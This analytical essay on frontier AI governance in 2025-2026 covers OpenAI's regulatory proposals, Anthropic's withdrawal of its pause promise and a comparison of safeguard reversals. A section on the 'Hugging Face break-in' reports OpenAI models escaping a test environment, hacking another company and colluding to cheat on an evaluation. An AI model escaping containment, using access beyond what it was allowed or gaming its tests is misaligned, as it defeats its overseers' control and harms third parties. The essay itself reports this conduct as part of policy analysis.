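Soon after Trump issued his order, Altman was in Washington asking Congress to fund more government testing and to reject proposals to require government approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI announced its own plan on 3 June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which also welcomed the order.

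In its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would run these evaluations once it had enough expertise and staff. The evaluations would be mandatory, which is more than Trump had asked for. But CAISI's job would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". A developer could release a model that did badly if it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

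The deadline could let developers legally release models that CAISI hasn't finished evaluating. Suppose five developers each release a top model every two months, and CAISI can finish 20 evaluations a year on time. The developers would need 30, so ten models a year would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that at this point "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". Developers would still face bad publicity and lawsuits, which may be enough for most harms, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic release. That would keep some of the pressure on CAISI to work quickly without rewarding developers when CAISI is short of staff.

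OpenAI did include some fixed standards, such as protecting unreleased weights from theft, and it wanted annual independent audits. It also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. But a model could meet that condition even if it did poorly in the evaluation, so the requirement isn't a licence either.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

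### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's new requests

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI staff later told a security conference the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement. Less than a month after the break-in, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety policy and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

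A rule that only required permission before release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The company's next request, on 21 August, addressed this gap. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, which OpenAI had lobbied against the year before, with two set standards. These would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to keep stronger security throughout development.

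On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into.

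Lehane did not renew OpenAI's earlier call for required government approval. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) could give the impression that he did, because it summarised the request as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". The only gate Lehane mentioned was an internal alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use Astra more widely. For details of a federal system, he referred readers to the June blueprint, which rules out a government veto.

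Lehane's most ambitious request was that governments establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If a regulator could enforce such a bar by halting a training run, it would be stronger in one respect than a requirement for approval before release, because it would apply earlier. But Lehane didn't say who would decide whether a developer had met the bar, or what would happen if it hadn't.

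| Date | In power | OpenAI's position | Strongest duty it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Biden, with a Democratic Senate | Licences for the most capable models | Permission |
| May 2025 | Trump, with a Republican Congress | No required approval, but "some policy" | None specified |
| June 2026 | Trump, newly in favour of voluntary tests | Mandatory tests without a veto | Standards, mainly for security |
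| August 2026 | Trump nationally, Democrats in California | A stronger SB 53 | Standards for monitoring and security |
| September 2026 | Trump | Mandatory national rules | Standards, perhaps including when to slow down |

OpenAI has therefore returned to part of Altman's 2023 list. It again asks for independent audits, the third item, and for the tests. But it no longer asks that a model pass the tests before release, and it still does not ask for a licensing agency.

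CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an OpenAI executive supported the FRONTIER Act, under which third parties would review companies' models. On 15 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had said OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress.

### Warnings about licensing and its substitutes

- On 16 May 2023, at the hearing where Altman asked for a licensing agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover something so vast.
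- In August 2025 OpenAI warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about the cost of complying with state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."
- In May 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the president that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing in practice, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). The restrictions on GPT-5.6 soon made his fear look reasonable.
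- On 18 June 2026 Khan warned that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI was ready, as OpenAI's blueprint might allow, the old rules would disappear before the new ones worked.
- On 15 July 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety plans, incident reports and audits. Eight weeks later he endorsed four more California bills.

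### Evidence of danger or an advantage over rivals?

Lehane said OpenAI was supporting bills it had not previously endorsed because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's specific requests support his explanation. It asked for monitoring during evaluations after its models had escaped from one, and for notice to victims after the models had broken into another company. It also said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the rules it proposed would stop it from going back to less burdensome safeguards.

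But the break-in can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had already proposed mandatory tests in June. Officials in Washington were worried by then about the hacking abilities of frontier models, so a more general fear of danger could explain the June proposal. Politics could also explain it, since OpenAI, like Trump in his order, didn't call for required approval, although unlike him it wanted the tests to be compulsory.

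The competing explanation is that large companies gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who heads the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez in August 2026 that stricter rules could create a "moat" around firms like OpenAI. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $25 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $500 million.

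OpenAI says the rules should apply only to the few frontier laboratories, and SB 53 already exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. These limits protect most start-ups, but not the few growing into serious rivals. Khan compares the cost of complying to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier laboratories. OpenAI can hardly dismiss this argument, having made much the same one when it resisted state rules in 2025. Kimura himself thought the rules might both protect OpenAI and be necessary.

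OpenAI's refusal to support licensing doesn't show whether it is seeking a competitive advantage or is worried about its own models. Licensing could be very effective at keeping competitors out, but it would also let officials stop OpenAI's own launches, as they briefly did with GPT-5.6. A company seeking an advantage might therefore prefer expensive duties that give officials no veto. A company that was frightened by its own models but distrusted officials' judgment might prefer the same rules.

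OpenAI's response to rules on which the two motives conflict would be better evidence. If Congress offered to pay for smaller developers' tests and audits, a company worried about danger should welcome the offer, while one that wanted to keep competitors out would have a reason to resist it. Khan's proposed extension would also be a good test, because it would delay OpenAI's models as well as its rivals' and add little to anyone's compliance costs. If OpenAI kept asking for strict rules after a rival had overtaken it, that would be informative too.

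OpenAI's actions while legislators can still change a bill deserve more weight than its later statements. In September 2026 Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against the bill before it passed.

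## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

American law doesn't require developers to get permission before they train or release a model, so one of the few checks on a dangerous model is the developer's own promise to stop. Anthropic (2023) made the best-known such promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Nine months later, it announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway because it wanted better protections first.

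### How the promise worked in 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, stated protections had to be in place before work continued. Anthropic credited the framework to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, and Holden Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals to develop it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the promise.

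Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

| Level | What the model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
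| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, like Claude 2 in 2023 | Basic security, usage rules and trained refusals |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that would stop most criminals from stealing the weights, and expert testers who try and fail to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Undefined, but Anthropic promised a definition before it trained ASL-3 models | Undefined |

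Anthropic wrote that under this scheme it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

Since nobody can test a model continuously during training, Anthropic built in a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and it aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail at about a sixth of the level where danger began. Suppose danger begins at 60 units, so models start to fail at 10. In the worst case, a model passes one test at just under 10 units and fails the next at just under 40, about 20 units below the danger level.

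If a model failed a test and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

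In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because reasoning otherwise could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. That commitment was therefore central to the safeguard, and dropping it in 2026 was a reversal, even though Anthropic kept the policy's name and many of its other parts.

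### Objections from the start

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Critics said in 2023 that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Others doubted that any company would pause while its rivals kept going. A third group thought the approach was a distraction and wanted governments to limit the size of training runs directly.

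In its own introduction to such policies that year, METR raised the related problem that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Anthropic had warned readers that its policy would change, but removing the pause was a larger change than the incremental updates it mostly expected, such as adding a level or adjusting a test.

### How versions 2.0 to 2.2 loosened the policy

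Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024. It still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections, but Anthropic had relaxed several rules. It raised the longest gap between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Signs that a model could copy itself and survive would now prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger protections.

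Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet confidently predict the size of a safety margin. It also admitted some small breaches, including finishing one set of tests three days late. These are reasonable grounds for changing testing rules. Anthropic also added a new threshold for models that speed up AI research.

A wider exception mattered more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces it to a footnote in version 2.0. The footnote said Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The 2023 exception had required an imminent global catastrophe, but from October 2024 the promise depended on what rivals did, though few readers seem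 to have noticed.

In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. In version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model. It also reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the filters than if someone stole the model.

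Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections that same month. The 2023 wording would also have required it to define ASL-4 before training its new models further, but it never produced a full definition. Each change has a plausible technical reason, but Anthropic relaxed the requirements just before they applied, as critics had predicted in 2023. These changes revised the policy but kept the promise to pause.

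### Version 3.0 against the original

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections that aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
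| Protections for much stronger models | Anthropic must have them | Mostly recommendations for the industry |
| How to judge safety at higher levels | A list of required measures, defined in advance | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |
| Paying for a pause | Plan finances to support one | No equivalent |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of goals |

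Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if all the competitors who have such models, or soon will, can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. If three companies are about equally advanced and one is careless, neither condition is met, so Anthropic has not promised to delay. Anthropic expects this situation most, since it justified the rewrite by the danger of careless rivals.

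Anthropic replaced the promise with two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as ambitious security research and central records of all important AI development work. Anthropic will publicly grade itself against these goals, but they are explicitly not hard commitments. The Risk Reports must cover the company's more dangerous internal models as well as those it has released, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

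Citing competitors' models as a justification applies the marginal-risk test from the debate over open weights. Anthropic had ruled this out in 2023 because it lets every developer justify itself by citing the others.

### The company's three reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: test results were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and some protections were impossible for any company to achieve alone.

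Anthropic's best example of ambiguity was biology. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that someone could make a weapon in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are in.

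Ambiguity makes it hard to persuade other companies or a government to act. It doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic should stop restraining itself, and in May 2025 the company had responded to this same uncertainty by turning the protections on. But ambiguity does make caution more burdensome, since a company that stops whenever it can't rule out danger will stop early and perhaps for a long time.

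Anthropic wrote that governments now put competitiveness and growth first, and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress. This was true in February 2026 but became less so within months as officials in Washington began restricting particular models. Some law also already existed. One critic of the rewrite pointed out that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers undertake to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. But each developer judges the risks largely by its own criteria, so the code is a weak substitute for a rule about when to stop.

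To illustrate the third reason, Anthropic cited the highest security standard for model weights from RAND, a research institute. The standard is meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". The example somewhat overstates the problem, because the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly RAND's next one down. Still, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed thieves within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

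Yet Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly the case where it couldn't build the protections in time. Its inability to build them explains why the promise would have been hard to keep, but showing that keeping it would have been wrong takes a further argument. Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

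The strength of that argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a combined risk of about 4.9%. If one stops for a year and the others don't change, the combined risk falls to about 3.9%. The pause backfires only if it makes each of the other four at least a quarter more dangerous, for example because they lose the benefit of the careful company's research. That could happen, but Anthropic offered no estimate, and it had known about the problem since 2023.

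Anthropic's models, however, had come much closer to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one. Anthropic was already writing reports on the same risk, so crossing that threshold alone probably wouldn't have forced a pause, though crossing the ones above it might have.

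### Karnofsky's case that the promise distorted judgment

Karnofsky published a defence of the rewrite on the day it appeared, arguing that the old policy was badly designed. He said he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that neither a new danger nor a recent disappointment with politics had prompted it.

Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the promise to pause made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down. That would have done the company great harm and, he thought, brought little public benefit. So the people assessing the risk were under great pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold, or that the protections were on track. Karnofsky didn't think they had judged unreasonably, but he had felt the pressure himself. A Risk Report should be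 easier to write candidly because its findings don't automatically force the company to stop or slow down.

He also thought the promise had worked well when the target was hard but achievable. Anthropic had become much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with biological and chemical weapons, because the policy made this a public goal that staff across the company knew its leaders supported. The security requirements worked less well. The effort to protect model weights may have drawn attention away from many duller security improvements. The ASL-4 goals were so remote that staff could only attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope for more time.

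The argument that a promise to pause puts pressure on a company to understate risk is convincing, and it comes from someone who would rather not have had to make it. The remedy is less convincing. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by dropping the promise or by letting outsiders judge the risk, and it mostly dropped the promise. Under version 3.0, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and outside review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". The company also still wants to sell the models it assesses, so part of the pressure remains.

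### Was a unilateral pause ever the goal?

Karnofsky wrote that he had never meant such policies to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The early texts largely support him about his own aims:

- METR's 2023 introduction, which he helped develop, suggested a clause that would let a company continue if others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to say openly that its own work was no longer safe.
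- In an October 2023 essay Karnofsky hoped that agreement on pausing under certain conditions would lead to well-enforced regulation.
- In his 2024 report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, he suggested that companies might stop following their commitments if someone who had made none was about to overtake them. But he also defined the commitments as including delays to development where necessary, without making those delays depend on what others did.

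Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, which was much narrower than METR's clause. Anthropic rejected competitors' behaviour as an excuse, planned its finances around a pause, and described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". Karnofsky didn't work there at the time. His account of what he wanted is consistent with what he wrote, but it doesn't describe what Anthropic promised. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally.

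Anthropic also didn't use the exception it had added in 2024. That would have required it to argue publicly that a competitor had crossed a threshold without adequate protection. Karnofsky feared that nobody would be alarmed by such an announcement, and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Rewriting the policy early avoided a last-minute retreat, but it also let Anthropic give up the promise without having to say that its models, or anyone else's, had become unsafe.

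### Broken trust and commercial interest

The critics' main complaint was about what people had been told. One wrote that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited him to hold the company accountable. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Many supporters thought the whole point of the policy was that danger would require a pause, so they rejected the idea that removing this requirement was a natural step for a "living document".

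Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of risk management was always likely to change beyond recognition. He was also surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and who had relied on it. It is fair to ask for specifics, and private conversations are hard to check. But Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment in its policy and to the British government, so the critics can show that without the conversations. The private assurances are relevant to a narrower charge, that staff hid how easily the company could change its mind.

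One defender, who had argued for these policies in 2023, answered that their value had always depended on governments turning them into law. Since that now looked very unlikely, he thought it made sense to switch to a policy built on transparency. A critic replied that if commercial pressure had forced Anthropic to abandon something good for human survival, the company should be saying so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky did write that companies couldn't be left to manage these risks alone, but only deep inside a very long post.

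Others pointed to money. Anthropic's leaders stood to become extremely rich if the company kept growing and sold shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These interests don't refute his arguments, which he had to make publicly and in detail, but they are a reason to give more weight to the parts that don't depend on his word. He volunteered the central fact himself, that the promise was about to become very expensive. Either commercial interest or a sincere belief that Anthropic should stay at the frontier could explain dropping it, and nothing published in February 2026 distinguishes between the two explanations.

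Williams and Freund first viewed the withdrawal negatively, then more positively. By their account, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worried that the company would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others would copy the withdrawal but not the reports. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

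### Google's weapons pledge and the White House commitments

Google dropped a voluntary limit a year before Anthropic did. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI uses the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, while Pichai was still in charge. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win.

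Google cited only competition when it dropped its promise not to make weapons. It couldn't have argued that tests were ambiguous or protections impossible, because any company can keep such a promise by turning down the work. The comparison is useful because competition was also Anthropic's main argument.

The voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 were broader and less demanding. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, publish their models' abilities and limits, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised research on AI's social risks and on its uses for problems such as disease. They set no danger level at which they would stop. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, so a company could do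 less without repudiating them. Anthropic stated in its 2023 policy that it was continuing to honour them.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Any company can consider pausing, and an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken this undertaking.

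Version 3.2, of 29 April, did more by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This goes some way towards having outsiders assess the risk, although the trust can't order a pause under the policy. Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to models that could replace the few hundred experts able to design them.

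The definition of a highly capable model has changed twice. Anthropic now considers its models highly capable if they could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. In July Anthropic added that AI doesn't meet the progress threshold if it only keeps the rate steady while other sources of progress slow down. AI could then be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is coherent, but the change also postpones when its remaining promises apply.

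### The slowdown talk of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier". Sam Altman replied that he agreed, and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models that September.

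On 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than were then in place. Amodei wrote that no accident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

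Anthropic delayed training because its protections fell short, which is very close to what the 2023 policy would have required. This time, however, no rule required the delay. Anthropic chose the standard, judged that it had not met it, and will decide when it has done enough. The company has now paused at least once, for a short time, but has not renewed its promise to do so. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

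The delay weakens the idea that a company in this race can never risk stopping alone. It doesn't refute Karnofsky, who was thinking of a pause that might last years. The delay is also evidence against a purely commercial reading of the February rewrite, but only weak evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, had suggested in September that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a short delay would cost a company little, and it could have commercial motives and still delay.

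Amodei also wants a law against the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. If a company finished a new model every two months, a 14-day wait would leave each model more than six weeks to work on its successor, while the wait Amodei proposed would leave it no time.

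Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought the plan was far too modest. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research to allow time for an international agreement.

### Altman and Brockman's limits, and Kaplan's reply

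Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This is another if-then commitment, but because laboratories would share it, it addresses the objection that a lone company would fall behind.

The suggested measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November, is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, measured before reinforcement learning begins. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculates it on private code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, had a perplexity of about 2.7 (a loss, or log perplexity, of about 0.99), equivalent to choosing among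 2.7 equally likely options for each word fragment. Models began solving open problems in mathematics when perplexity had fallen to about 2.1 (a loss of about 0.76).

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

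A limit on loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general index of ability. By the same figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

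Loss is also easy to manipulate. A company could change its training so that loss gets worse while the finished model stays just as capable. If only the first stage of training were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous route. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

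Labs also can't currently compare their scores, because each tests its models on its own code. A lab whose code is more repetitive will get a lower loss from an equally capable model. Kaplan suggested also tracking the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

These are good objections to relying on one number, and Anthropic has an interest in them only if its models would reach the limit early. But his additional measures bring back the problem Anthropic described in February, because they require judgments about ambiguous results. The Rupture Brief noted that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier, while Kaplan did raise the idea of evaluators inside the laboratories. Such evaluators could also relieve the pressure Karnofsky described if they, and not the company that would have to stop, decide when a model has reached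 a limit.

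## What drove the reversals: the seven cases compared

Most of the reversals, including Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, have several possible explanations. Comparing the cases helps narrow these down, because the safeguards were a much greater burden on some advocates than on others, and several advocates later returned to their earlier positions.

| Safeguard | Who changed | Stated reason | What else had changed | Who bore the cost | Return by December 2026 |
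|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment tools | Pretrial Justice Institute, 2020 | Biased data, weak predictions | Disappointing results, new leaders, more emphasis on race | Courts and accused people | No |
| RLHF | None of its inventors | – | It became a commercial success | Developers, though it improved their products | – |
| Content filters | Nobody rejected filtering itself | Too many harmless messages blocked | Models became more dangerous | Mainly users whose messages were harmless | – |
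| Text watermarks | OpenAI, which shelved its own | Easy to evade, unfair to some writers | A survey suggested users might leave | OpenAI | Partial, in the EU |
| Open weights | OpenAI by 2023, Meta from 2025 | Danger and competition | Models became valuable products | The companies | Partial, by both |
| Government approval | Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | Rules could go too far | New government, DeepSeek's success | OpenAI, through delays | Partial: mandatory tests without a veto |
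| Promise to pause | Anthropic, 2026 | Ambiguous tests, hostile politics, protections no company could build alone | Its models neared the thresholds | Anthropic | A delay, but no new promise |

Early advocates fully reversed on only four of the seven safeguards: risk assessment tools, open weights, government approval and the promise to pause. OpenAI never said it opposed text watermarks, and advocates of RLHF and content filters mostly tried to improve those methods. These three cases are still useful for comparison, because a cause that was also present where advocates kept a safeguard can't by itself explain why others dropped theirs.

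### Six possible causes

*Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019) examines why groups joined or left the rival camps in German energy policy between 1983 and 2013. It draws on an older distinction between two ways a policy's results affect its supporters. Results give people information, which can change their beliefs, and they also create winners and losers. Evidence that a safeguard fails or does harm is information, while costs and rivals affect who gains and who loses. Politics and an advocate's own aims can change independently of both effects.

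Each cause predicts different answers to three questions:

| Cause | Example | Did the evidence change before the position did? | Did advocates who bore no cost change too? | Did the position turn back when incentives did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard fails | A filter misses most threats | Yes | Yes | No |
| It harms the people it was meant to protect | A filter blocks the minority it should shield | Yes | Yes | No |
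| It costs the advocate too much | Tests delay a product | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if the cost falls |
| Rivals do not follow | Customers move to a company without the safeguard | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if rivals adopt it too |
| Politics change | A new government dislikes the rule | Not necessarily | Perhaps | Yes, if politics change back |
| The advocate's aims change | A charity gives a different goal priority | Not necessarily | Only if they share the new aims | No |

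The money a company spends on a safeguard is easy to confuse with the revenue it loses to rivals that don't have one. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million a year on a safeguard and loses 5% of its revenue to such rivals. The safeguard costs it $1.2 billion a year, and a law that bound every competitor would save it $1 billion of that. A company worried mainly about rivals should welcome the law, while one that objects to the $200 million should still resist it.

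The answers are evidence of what drove a reversal, but not proof, because an advocate may know things it hasn't published, and its incentives often change at the same time as the evidence about the safeguard.

### Did the evidence change before the position did?

The evidence on pretrial risk assessment tools did change before the Pretrial Justice Institute reversed its position, though by less than the institute's firm language in 2020 suggests. Robinson and Koepke (2019) reviewed the research in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, two months before the reversal. They presented the case against the tools sympathetically but thought it unclear whether the tools typically caused large and lasting reductions in jailing.

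Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan were among the reviewers of drafts of that brief, but Desmarais and colleagues defended the tools in a 2021 assessment of the evidence. Experts who knew the same research could evidently disagree about whether to support the tools.

The Pretrial Justice Institute also observed that success in the places that had undertaken reform "hasn't hinged on an assessment tool". If so, the tools were unnecessary, which is a good reason to stop promoting them but doesn't show that they did harm. For that, the institute relied on the older argument about biased data.

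The part of the policy that Anthropic had tried had worked fairly well. The company wrote in February 2026 that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It expected trouble at higher levels, which it hadn't reached. Experience had exposed real defects in the policy, since the thresholds were hard to judge and Karnofsky had felt the promise to pause distorting risk assessments. But Anthropic had never had to keep that promise, so it couldn't have observed that pausing fails.

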